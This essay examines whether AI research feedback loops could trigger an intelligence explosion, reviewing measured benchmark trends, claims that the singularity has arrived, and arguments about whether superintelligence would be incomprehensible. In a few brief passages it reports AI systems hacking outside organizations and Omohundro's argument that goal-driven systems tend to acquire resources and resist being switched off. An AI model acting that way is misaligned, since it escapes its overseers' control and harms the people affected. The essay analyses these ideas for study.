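Even above the threshold, software would not become infinitely good after 55 months. Ord attributes that result to the assumption that each improvement feeds back instantly. An AI system has to design and train its successor before the successor can start work, so capability rises in steps. Ord calls the duration of a step the "generation time", a term also used for nuclear reactors.

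Suppose that capability starts at 1 and that each month adds the square of its current level, the same feedback as in von Foerster's population equation. If growth is continuous, capability becomes infinite after one month. If it happens in monthly steps, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth month. It never becomes infinite, because each step adds a finite amount and there are only finitely many steps before any date.

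Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the steps shorten toward zero. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AIs that do research double the speed of computers in two years and then run on the faster machines, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and speed becomes infinite after four years. The steps also have to shorten quickly enough. If they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length has no limit, so growth never reaches infinity.

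Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink to nothing. A system could rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but training a better underlying model takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. Eth and Davidson note that developers could shorten training by spending part of each efficiency gain on speed. With a thirtyfold gain, they could train a model with ten times the effective computing power in a third of the time. Ord agrees this might shorten the loop substantially but expects the loop to reach a minimum length eventually.

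He considers it plausible that progress would be exponential while people do the research, faster than exponential while AI shortens the loop, and exponential again at a much higher rate once the loop can't get any shorter. It would then level off at a ceiling, which could come from the chips, the type of neural network, the training data or the limits of intelligence itself. At a ceiling, *r* falls to zero because more research no longer improves the software.

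Nobody knows how high that ceiling is. Eth and Davidson give two reasons to think it is far above the level of the first AI systems able to do all the research. Human abilities vary widely, which suggests that people are nowhere near a limit. And developers will probably train those first systems with many times more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood, so training could become much more efficient. Both reasons suggest a good deal of room for improvement, but they give little indication of how much. If the ceiling were 30 times the starting level, software would reach it after about five doublings, and it would hardly matter whether *r* had been 0.8 or 1.2.

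### How strong the loop is in 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made the most careful public attempt to measure the loop. They ask whether AI progress would accelerate without any growth in human labor or computing power, which could happen even while people still do part of the research. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. On their figures, raising the index by one point takes about 15 percent more software efficiency, which requires about 15 percent more research effort when *r* is about 1. So the loop sustains an acceleration if a model that scores one point higher increases its developer's research effort by more than 15 percent.

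Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. The company's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in April 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9 percent per point, well short of 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops "are not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening.

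The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The fourfold figure is self-reported and very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, got answers of 1.4 to 2 times in its own survey of technical workers, which would mean only 2 to 4 percent per point. But the threshold could also be lower. If software improves tenfold a year and *r* is 2.1, it drops to about 7 percent, and the 9 percent implied by the fourfold figure would exceed it. The 9 percent is also an average over the whole period. If all of the gain came with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17 percent. Two of these researchers describe the calibration as "very loose" in a METR note (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

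Several measurements suggest that the feedback loop is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making decisions about AI research, its 2025 models beat the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. The code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day has grown about eightfold since 2024. At OpenAI, the share of research computing power used to run AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months, though it may have started from almost nothing. These are the companies' own figures, and the last two measure how much the companies use AI rather than how much faster research has become.

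Models perform unevenly on research tasks. They generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem, but usually fail at complex debugging. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that much of an AI researcher's work consists of tasks that take a person a few hours, which is within the range of current systems. But Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) points out that people still choose the goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure. If that work can't be automated, it sets the limit of 1/(1 − *f*).

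### What researchers expect

Expectations exceed what has been measured so far. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Clark gives a 60 percent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI to improve itself without human intervention soon, as reported in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026). Forecasters in a 2025 METR study were more doubtful about rapid acceleration. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and software, would triple its pace by 2029, and the median forecaster with a strong track record gave 8 percent. The most recent forecast, a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, is bolder. Its title, listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI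 Companies* (2026), is "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All."

Pachocki and Clark also co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Eth and Davidson. People who build these systems, academics and the researchers who estimated *r* now treat the question as serious, but their agreement on that is no evidence about the value of *r*.

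Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would progress from a coding assistant to an independent developer, but disagreed about what would follow. Those at universities were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

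The sample probably overstates concern among AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found many of the 25 who took part through recommendations or by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion." The definition they gave participants also described "exponential growth in AI capabilities," which the equation produces only when *r* is exactly 1. A participant could therefore agree that such an explosion is possible without expecting *r* to exceed 1. One researcher at a leading company compared the singularity to an event horizon and couldn't picture what it would be like to have built something that improved itself so quickly. That is Vinge's claim about foresight, and the equation has no bearing on it.

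### A threshold without a jump

The feedback loop in AI research fits the idea of a phase transition better than population growth or the human brain does. It has a measurable driver, the strength of the feedback, with a critical value of 1. At that threshold, the effect of additional capability changes from slowing growth to speeding it up. Capability itself rises smoothly through the threshold, as the neutron count did in Chicago, so a company could cross it and have only slightly better models the next day.

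Progress would probably be fast even below the threshold, because feedback multiplies the growth that comes from adding people and chips. In the long run, it multiplies that growth rate by 1/(1 − *k*), the same formula as for the pile, where *k* is now the strength of the loop as a fraction of the critical strength. A loop at half the critical strength doubles the growth rate, and one at nine-tenths multiplies it by ten. Cunningham and colleagues calculate a value of 9 percent against a threshold of 15 percent, which puts the loop at a little over half the critical strength. AI research should therefore respond more strongly to extra inputs as the loop nears the threshold, like a magnet cooling toward its critical temperature. This stronger response could be a warning sign if the loop strengthens gradually enough for the growth rate to keep up.

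The resemblance is weaker after the threshold, because growth that keeps speeding up is not a stable new phase. Where that growth ends depends on limits that the equation leaves out. If a stable state follows, it is more likely to be the plateau at the end of Ord's sequence than anything at *r* = 1.

Whether progress is accelerating can depend on how we measure it, because exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Ord shows that growth that reaches infinity at a finite date would still do so on that scale. But a measure of broader abilities need not show the same growth. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI's ability to improve algorithms, and perhaps to do mathematics and coding, will accelerate well before its ability to do work whose results are harder to check. AI's ability to do AI research could therefore explode without a comparable explosion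 in its other abilities, and that would not yet be superintelligence.

Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can't establish whether growth will continue to infinity, because that depends on returns at levels of capability that nobody has reached. He also points out that progress could be dangerous even if the growth curve kept its shape. For example, if AI made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would happen every year.

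Outsiders might not see this happening. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, mostly to protect their lead or to save scarce computing power. A fifth expected a public release. Fermi's team could follow its reaction with a neutron counter beside the pile. The nearest equivalents for AI are figures such as the time it takes to develop each new model and the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Ord and Cunningham and colleagues want companies to disclose such figures.

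## Measured AI progress from 2023 to 2026

People outside the AI companies follow progress mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and indexes that combine many benchmarks. Scores on several individual benchmarks have recently risen from near zero to near perfect in about a year, which looks like a phase transition. The best-known combined index, however, rose steadily over the same period.

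ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on September 3. The foundation ran the models with its own standard software, so these results are comparable. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing what the model keeps in its context, a difference of about 37 points due to the software around the model.

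FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. The best system solved about 5 percent of them when the tier launched in July 2025, and Astra solved 97.6 percent in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch AI, which runs the test, corrected errors affecting 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. These changes make the two scores hard to compare exactly, but they can't explain the increase. Even if errors had hidden 42 percent of the correct solutions in 2025, the true starting score would have been only about 9 percent.

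### A steady index and sudden scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index places AI models on one scale by assuming that each model has a single level of ability and each benchmark has its own difficulty. The scale is arbitrary, according to Globaia, which publishes a chart of the index. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch recalculates the index.

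According to Epoch AI, the record score on this index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. That trend predicts a record of 165.3 on the day OpenAI began releasing Astra, and Epoch scored Astra at 167. Astra, which more than doubled Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3, was therefore about six weeks ahead of the trend on this index.

Both results can be right, because a benchmark score is usually an S-shaped function of ability. Epoch's method uses the logistic curve:

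score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*x* − *d*)))

Here *x* is the model's ability, *d* is the ability needed to get half the problems right, and *s* is the slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, by e^*s*. Raising the score from 5 percent (odds of 1 to 19) to 95 percent (19 to 1) multiplies the odds by 361, which takes 5.9/*s* points. With a slope of 0.4, that is a little under 15 points, or about a year of progress at 15 points a year.

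The table follows a benchmark with that slope while ability rises by exactly 15 points a year.

| Month | Ability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 135 | 0.01% |
| −6 | 142.5 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 150 | 5% |
| 3 | 153.75 | 19% |
| 6 | 157.5 | 51% |
| 9 | 161.25 | 83% |
| 12 | 165 | 96% |
| 18 | 172.5 | 99.8% |

Someone who saw only the scores would probably guess that something extraordinary had happened between months 0 and 12. This effect is separate from that of all-or-nothing scoring and would occur even if every problem gave partial credit.

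The actual records fit this explanation fairly well. The models that scored 0.5, 30 and 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 score 155.0, 161.6 and 167 on Epoch's index. A logistic curve through the first and last of them has a slope of 0.48. It predicts 11 percent for Opus 5, which actually got 30 percent, but the curve would match if the model's true ability were 2.6 points higher, which is within Epoch's margin of error. A curve through the two FrontierMath Tier 4 scores needs a slope of only about 0.34, because the index record rose by more than 19 points between them.

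So neither climb requires a jump in general ability. But a smooth index doesn't rule out a jump in one narrow skill, because averaging many tests would hide it. The benchmarks in the news at any given time are also likely to be the ones whose scores are rising fastest, because designers choose problems that current models fail and people lose interest once models solve nearly all of them.

Progress along the straight line is fast but shows no sudden break, whether measured by the odds of success or by the length of task a model can complete. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.4, a year's gain of 14 points multiplies the odds of success by about 270. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Naam, reports that a gain of about five points on the index has corresponded to a doubling in the length of software task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. At 14 points a year,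 that length doubles about every four months and grows sevenfold in a year.

### The change of slope in 2024

The record contains one clear change of pace. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch's trend line for the leading non-reasoning models rises by 6 points a year, while its line for the leading reasoning models rises by 14.

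The two lines show that progress sped up with reasoning models rather than jumping suddenly. On the day the first one was released, the new line was 4.7 points above the old one. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the old rate and is no larger than the uncertainty in where a new model would fall on either line. By mid-November 2026, the gap had grown to about 21 points, or more than three years of progress at the old rate. Most of that gap came from the new line's steeper slope.

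Fitting separate lines to two kinds of model partly assumes the break it finds. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration more fairly, by fitting several kinds of curve, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to part of the data and checking how well each predicted the rest. Three of the four capability measures it examined showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

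The date of the acceleration is less certain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data going back to 2021, put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. It found progress of about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after. It also found that the length of tasks AI can handle, as measured by METR, began to grow 40 percent faster in October 2024. The five-month difference probably means little, since the estimates for the oldest models are very uncertain.

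### Task lengths that METR can no longer measure

METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists estimates of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure was twice the previous record, set two months earlier, and many people took it as a sign that progress was accelerating.

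However, METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model usually fails in order to estimate the model's limit, and Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set. In May 2026, METR said that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The chart that many people would check first for evidence of a transition therefore stopped being informative in the same months that AI companies reported their work was speeding up.

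Naam doubts that these task lengths describe real work. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for AI systems on tasks inside the two companies. By his reading, models reach 80 percent success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates converted from index scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

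Part of that gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. Even with the full tenfold correction, models would handle tasks only a quarter to a third as long as the index implies. Naam also finds that the figure at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecast. For a transition, the growth rate matters more than the gap, since he calculates that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings, but a few months at one company are too little to establish a trend.

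Epoch has begun to test models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard expected of an employee. Even the two in the title, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index, fell short. Both were very new, with release dates of November 9 and 17 according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

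### Anthropic's faster year

The strongest evidence of a second bend comes from Anthropic's internal data, which METR staff studied from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI-assisted research.

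METR considers the estimate very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times for progress on well-defined tasks. The index covers work that is easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check much of the conclusion.

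The result also depends on unreleased models. Anthropic's estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7 times, and METR's is higher because it includes these newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi thinks that the acceleration is real and alarming. But he accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. Todd had warned in the spring, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Mythos was one data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain.

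Epoch's public scores give a partial check. The score of Anthropic's best model rose by about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, then 1.7 times as fast, by about 22 points a year, until June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set an industry record. The later rate falls to 18 points a year if measured to Opus 5 in July, which scored slightly lower. Anthropic was also 3 points behind OpenAI at the start of this period, so some of its progress was catching up, as Naam points out. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

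The pace of public progress across the industry did not double. At double the pace, or 28 points a year from October 2025, the record score would have reached about 178 by early September 2026, but Astra scored 167. Epoch's trend line predicts a score of 168 for mid-November, with a 90 percent prediction interval of 164 to 174, so a new model could be five months ahead of the line and still be within normal variation. If other companies have also sped up internally, later scores on the index may take a while to show it.

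### How often technologies jump

The history of other technologies helps in judging how likely a real jump is. AI Impacts looked for jumps in 37 technological trends, in a project that Katja Grace summarized in 2020. It found ten events that clearly produced more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate, including early transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge and the first nuclear weapons. The researchers chose some trends because they expected to find jumps in them, so a random sample would probably contain fewer.

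Nuclear weapons are the most famous case, and the size of the jump depends on the measure. AI Impacts estimated that the jump in energy released per kilogram of explosive equaled about 7,000 years of earlier progress. It found no clear jump in energy per dollar, because the first bombs were extremely expensive.

AI has had no comparable jump on a broad measure. At the current rate, a ten-year jump on the Epoch index would be 140 points, and Astra scores only about 41 points above GPT-4. Because AI is improving so fast, "years of earlier progress" is a very demanding standard, and a jump worth two years could matter a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 has almost no earlier trend to measure against, because AI systems had barely begun to score on it. AI Impacts leaves out such cases, giving the example that the first scooter of a new brand raises the number of those scooters from zero to one, which is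 infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate.

AI Impacts also considers why AI might be an exception to the rule that large jumps are rare. One argument is that intelligence may depend on a single simple idea that nobody has found yet. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple and valuable things, and large jumps are still rare. Another argument is that a company can run thousands of copies of a new system as soon as it has built one. But that is true of any software, and each copy normally replaces a slightly worse program that was already running everywhere. Copying can therefore magnify a jump, but it is hard to see how it could cause one.

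A third argument is that, because a machine's skills are uneven, it will probably be far better than people at some parts of a job by the time it is good enough at every part to replace them. AI Impacts replies that this happens whenever one kind of process replaces another, and that people can use a machine for what it does well long before it can do the whole job. Developments since then support that reply. Companies now use AI systems that do research mathematics but fail Epoch's employee test. Their superhuman skills are appearing one at a time, in public, rather than all at once when AI first matches a person.

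Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes, for planning purposes, that general capability will not jump as long as computing power and research effort increase gradually. If this holds, developers can find a safety method's flaws on today's systems before they rely on it for much stronger ones. The assumption still allows for very fast progress in calendar time, because AI systems may themselves increase the research effort.

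It would fail if general capability had a threshold of its own, for example if many skills depended on the same missing component. Training models to reason is the closest example so far, since it improved results in many fields at once. By Epoch's figures, it initially added at most about nine months' worth of progress, and then more than doubled the rate of progress. This is only one case, and a different component could behave differently, but it suggests that developers may first get an important new method in a weak form and then spend years improving it, as Christiano would expect.

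### Announcements that the singularity has begun

Before Altman said in July 2026 that we are now in the singularity, he had written in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started." He based this on what people could already do with ChatGPT and coding agents, and gave no threshold or benchmark. He also described technological progress as "one smooth curve" that only looks vertical ahead, with no break in the trend. Kevin Kelly had used the same argument against the idea of a singularity.

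Others made similar announcements in 2026. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke in May of the "foothills of the singularity", and that Elon Musk declared its arrival a few weeks before Altman did. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Musk pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside organizations and solved open mathematical problems. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, replied that the hacking showed incompetence in containing the systems. He has a point. Hacking is a poor measure of an AI system's ability because its success also depends on how good the security is.

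The Week also quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who complains that none of the executives has defined the term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that people might not notice the moment, just as someone falling into a large black hole would not feel themselves cross its horizon. He may be right, but people can't cite the crossing as a fact about 2026 if they have no way to detect it.

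On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Musk called the proof a feat of superintelligence. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that on November 22 he went further and declared on X that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. He named no model and gave no evidence in that post.

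Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, answered the same day. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) prints his reply. He observes that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours and companies have billions of hours of training data. He adds that robots can't come close to what an eight-year-old does without training, and he calls this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence."

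Musk judged AI by its best performance and LeCun by some of its worst. A single proof, however great, can't show that AI is superior in virtually all cognitive work. LeCun's examples don't settle the question either, because driving and handling objects are only partly cognitive, and "virtually all" allows exceptions. Epoch's employee test is better evidence against Musk because it consists of the kind of research and office work that a superintelligence should find easy.

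In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead judge AI by its effects on the economy and society, which they expect to take decades. After researchers invent a method, companies have to build products with it, and people and institutions then have to change how they work. Factories had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

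A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because mathematicians can accept a proof without reorganizing anything. The AI companies are harder to reconcile with it, because they can use a new model before anyone else has it and, if METR is right about Anthropic, it changed how it does research in about a year.

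## Whether a superintelligent mind would be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs

Even a perfect record of AI progress would not show whether people can foresee or understand what a superintelligence does. Vinge thought they could not, and he argued this mainly by comparing people with animals. In his 1993 paper, which The Decoder republished, he observes that animals often adapt to a problem no faster than natural selection allows, because they test each alternative by living or dying. People can test alternatives in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run such tests faster still, and he concluded that the result would differ from the human past as radically as people differ from "the lower animals". On this view, human forecasts fail once greater minds start making the important decisions, because those forecasts assume that people make them.

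This reasoning concerns speed, but Vinge did not think speed was the most important difference. He called a human-like mind that merely runs fast "weakly superhuman", and doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever reach a human insight. The comparison with dogs therefore requires a difference in the quality of thought, which the argument about faster trials can't establish. Vinge wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen soon after the event. In the same paper, he nevertheless made predictions beyond the barrier he described, including that strongly superhuman minds will communicate far faster than speech allows and will copy and merge parts of themselves.

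David Wolpert (2022), a physicist and computer scientist, uses the comparison with dogs in *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?* In a version for the magazine *Aeon*, which the Santa Fe Institute excerpts, he suspects that his dog can't imagine that people make its food cans from processed rocks, or that machines draw the white lines in the sky. The dog has no way even to ask about these things. There might be whole subjects that people can't ask about either, without ever noticing.

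Kelly objects to the comparison in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argues that intelligence consists of many abilities that vary separately, so animals, people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it hid thousands of acorns better than any person could. The objection is fair, since nobody has a unit for the distance between a dog and a person, so nobody can measure out the same distance above people. But superintelligence can be defined without a single scale, as a machine that beats the best people at nearly every ability, taken one at a time.

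### Foreseeing who wins

One part of Vinge's barrier is sound. A weaker player can't predict a stronger one exactly, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, explains. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play at least as well by making those moves. But a weaker player can still predict many of the moves, because someone who guesses nine out of ten correctly can play far worse than the computer if the tenth guess is usually a blunder.

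In *Belief in Intelligence*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky asks what one can know about a much stronger chess player. He can't say what Kasparov would play in a given position. He can only pick the move that looks best to him, and he would guess the same move for an ordinary grandmaster. But he can predict that the game will end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won. Even someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can quantify such forecasts using players' ratings. A player rated *D* points above an opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a win, so Kasparov at 2,850 should take about 88 percent of the points from a grandmaster at 2,500.

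In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict the destination before he gets into the car. To do this, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. He doesn't need to know the city himself, or even where the trip starts.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* generalizes the point: as a program gets smarter, people become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the final outcome. They can't infer the outcome from unpredictability alone, because a player who moves at random is also hard to predict and almost always loses. They need to know what the player wants, how good it is, and how capable its opponents are. If two equally capable systems wanted opposite things, an onlooker could predict neither the moves nor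 the winner.

When people know the goal, they can predict only what the goal covers. If a superintelligence wanted to eliminate malaria, people could reasonably expect malaria to disappear, but the method might be a vaccine, a change to mosquitoes or something nobody has thought of, and each would affect everything else very differently. This problem doesn't show up in chess, where only the result matters. *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice also knows a chess program won't reach out and upset the board. A superintelligence acting in the world would have no such boundary.

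When people don't know a mind's goal, greater ability makes it harder to predict. Suppose a passenger doesn't know where the driver wants to go. After an hour, a bad driver will probably still be in the neighborhood, while a good one could be almost anywhere within sixty miles. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue wrote its goal into the program, but developers train today's large neural networks on examples and rewards, then have to infer their goals from their behavior. People can still make a few predictions without knowing the goal. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that a system with almost any goal will tend to acquire resources and resist being switched off, since both help with most goals. That is useful, but people can infer little from it about what the world would look like after superintelligence.

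The people or machines that design a system smarter than themselves face the same limit. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, they have to approve the design without knowing exactly what the system will see, think or do. They can still reason about every case at once. For example, a programmer can prove that a sorting program will put any list in order without knowing which lists it will get. But nobody can yet define "safe" or "good for people" as precisely as "in order", so this kind of foresight is possible in principle but hard to achieve for the properties that matter most.

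### What insects know about people

The animal comparison may be too pessimistic. Writing to a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, the programmer Hal Finney (1998, *Singularity*) considers the version in which people stand to posthuman minds as insects stand to people. He says insects probably understand nothing, so the fair comparison is with their instincts, which contain a rough model of the world that works on people at its own level of detail. Butterflies flee from large animals, including people, some of whom are trying to catch them. Lice, ants and cockroaches have long lived off people without any idea of what a city is. People might likewise draw some correct, simple conclusions about posthumans whose thoughts they could never follow.

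Butterflies presumably fled from large animals before there were people, so a crude rule can apply to a kind of mind that didn't exist when the rule arose. Finney suggests that Robin Hanson's reasoning from competition and selection might give people rules of this sort. Physics supplies others, since any machine needs energy and must get rid of heat.

But Finney's examples are insects that did well. The Rocky Mountain locust formed swarms of trillions in the 1870s and was extinct about thirty years later, probably because settlers plowed and irrigated the valleys where it laid its eggs. The locust's instincts could not represent farming, and the farmers had no plan to exterminate it. Insects that do cope with people also acquired their models in a way that people would not want to copy, since a population becomes resistant to an insecticide when most of the insects without resistance die.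 Finney is right that a much weaker mind can predict some things, but it may fail to predict the event that decides its future.

### Extreme slow motion

In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) rejects the animal comparison with a result from computer science. A machine with a fixed number of internal states and nothing to write on can do only simple jobs. It can tell whether a text has an even number of commas, because it only has to store "even" or "odd". It can't check whether brackets nested to any depth match, because it runs out of states to count with. With an unlimited tape to write on, the machine becomes a Turing machine, and a Turing machine with suitable rules can imitate any other.

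Computer scientists have found no way to build a machine as far above Turing's as his are above the comma counter. Extra tapes, better parts and different designs change how long a computation takes, but not which problems the machine can eventually solve. Aaronson puts people above this threshold, so he doubts that future AI could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. In his view, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would be impressive, but people could still understand what it did by playing history back "in extreme slow motion".

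The table shows how slow the motion would be. Its last column uses the million-fold difference in speed that Vinge imagines between a confined machine and its human guards.

| Machine thinks for | Person follows at 1/10,000 of the speed | Person follows at 1/1,000,000 of the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 1 minute | 7 days | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 14 months | 114 years |
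| 1 day | 27 years | 2,700 years |

Somebody who began following the slower of these machines at the age of 20, and never slept, would be somewhere in its third day at 80. Aaronson's argument therefore gives Vinge nearly everything he needs about foresight, because a calculation that takes 27 years can't tell anyone what will happen tomorrow. It challenges only the claim that people could never understand such a mind's actions afterwards. (In the same post, Aaronson guessed that human-level AI was many centuries or even millennia away. That now looks far too long, but his argument about universality doesn't depend on the date.)

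In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch claims that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that any other being could. If people lacked only the speed or memory to understand something that aliens or machines could, they could get more of both from computers, as they already do. Deutsch argues that any other obstacle would mean that part of the world was beyond explanation, and that believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural.

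The part about speed and memory is fairly strong. The rest assumes what it needs to prove, because something can have an explanation that one kind of mind is unable to form. No dog will ever explain the white lines in the sky, for example, though they are not supernatural. Deutsch would answer that dogs don't create explanations at all, and that a mind that can create them has no upper limit on what it can explain. He supports this with other systems that became universal through a small change. Roman numerals, for example, need new symbols for ever larger numbers, while ten digits and place value are enough to write any number. These cases show that such jumps are possible, but not that the human mind has made one. Deutsch thinks it has. Philosophers who believe in cognitive closure, the thesis that some truths are permanently out of reach of a given kind of mind, disagree.

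### Carrying out a thought without understanding it

A machine needs surprisingly few rules to be universal in Turing's sense. In 1996 Yurii Rogozhin published a universal machine with 22, each of which fixes what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. A border collie called Chaser learned the names of more than a thousand toys, so a patient trainer could perhaps teach a dog 22 rules, with mats on the floor to mark the states. Given enough tape and time, the dog could then carry out any computation, including, if brains are computable, a simulation of its trainer. It would still not understand things its trainer does, such as where its food can came from. Somebody would have to write the program on the tape for the dog, but people working through a superintelligence's thoughts step by step would largely depend on someone else for the program too.

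A reader on Arbital raises the same issue about Deep Blue, asking whether a person could predict its moves by working through the program on paper. In principle, a person could. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second, so at one position a second, a three-minute move would take about 1,100 years. The person would then know the move but might still not understand why it was good.

So people differ from dogs because they can invent programs, notice patterns in what the programs do, and give reasons, not because they can carry out every step. Deutsch's claim is about these abilities, which makes it more relevant than Aaronson's, but no theorem supports it.

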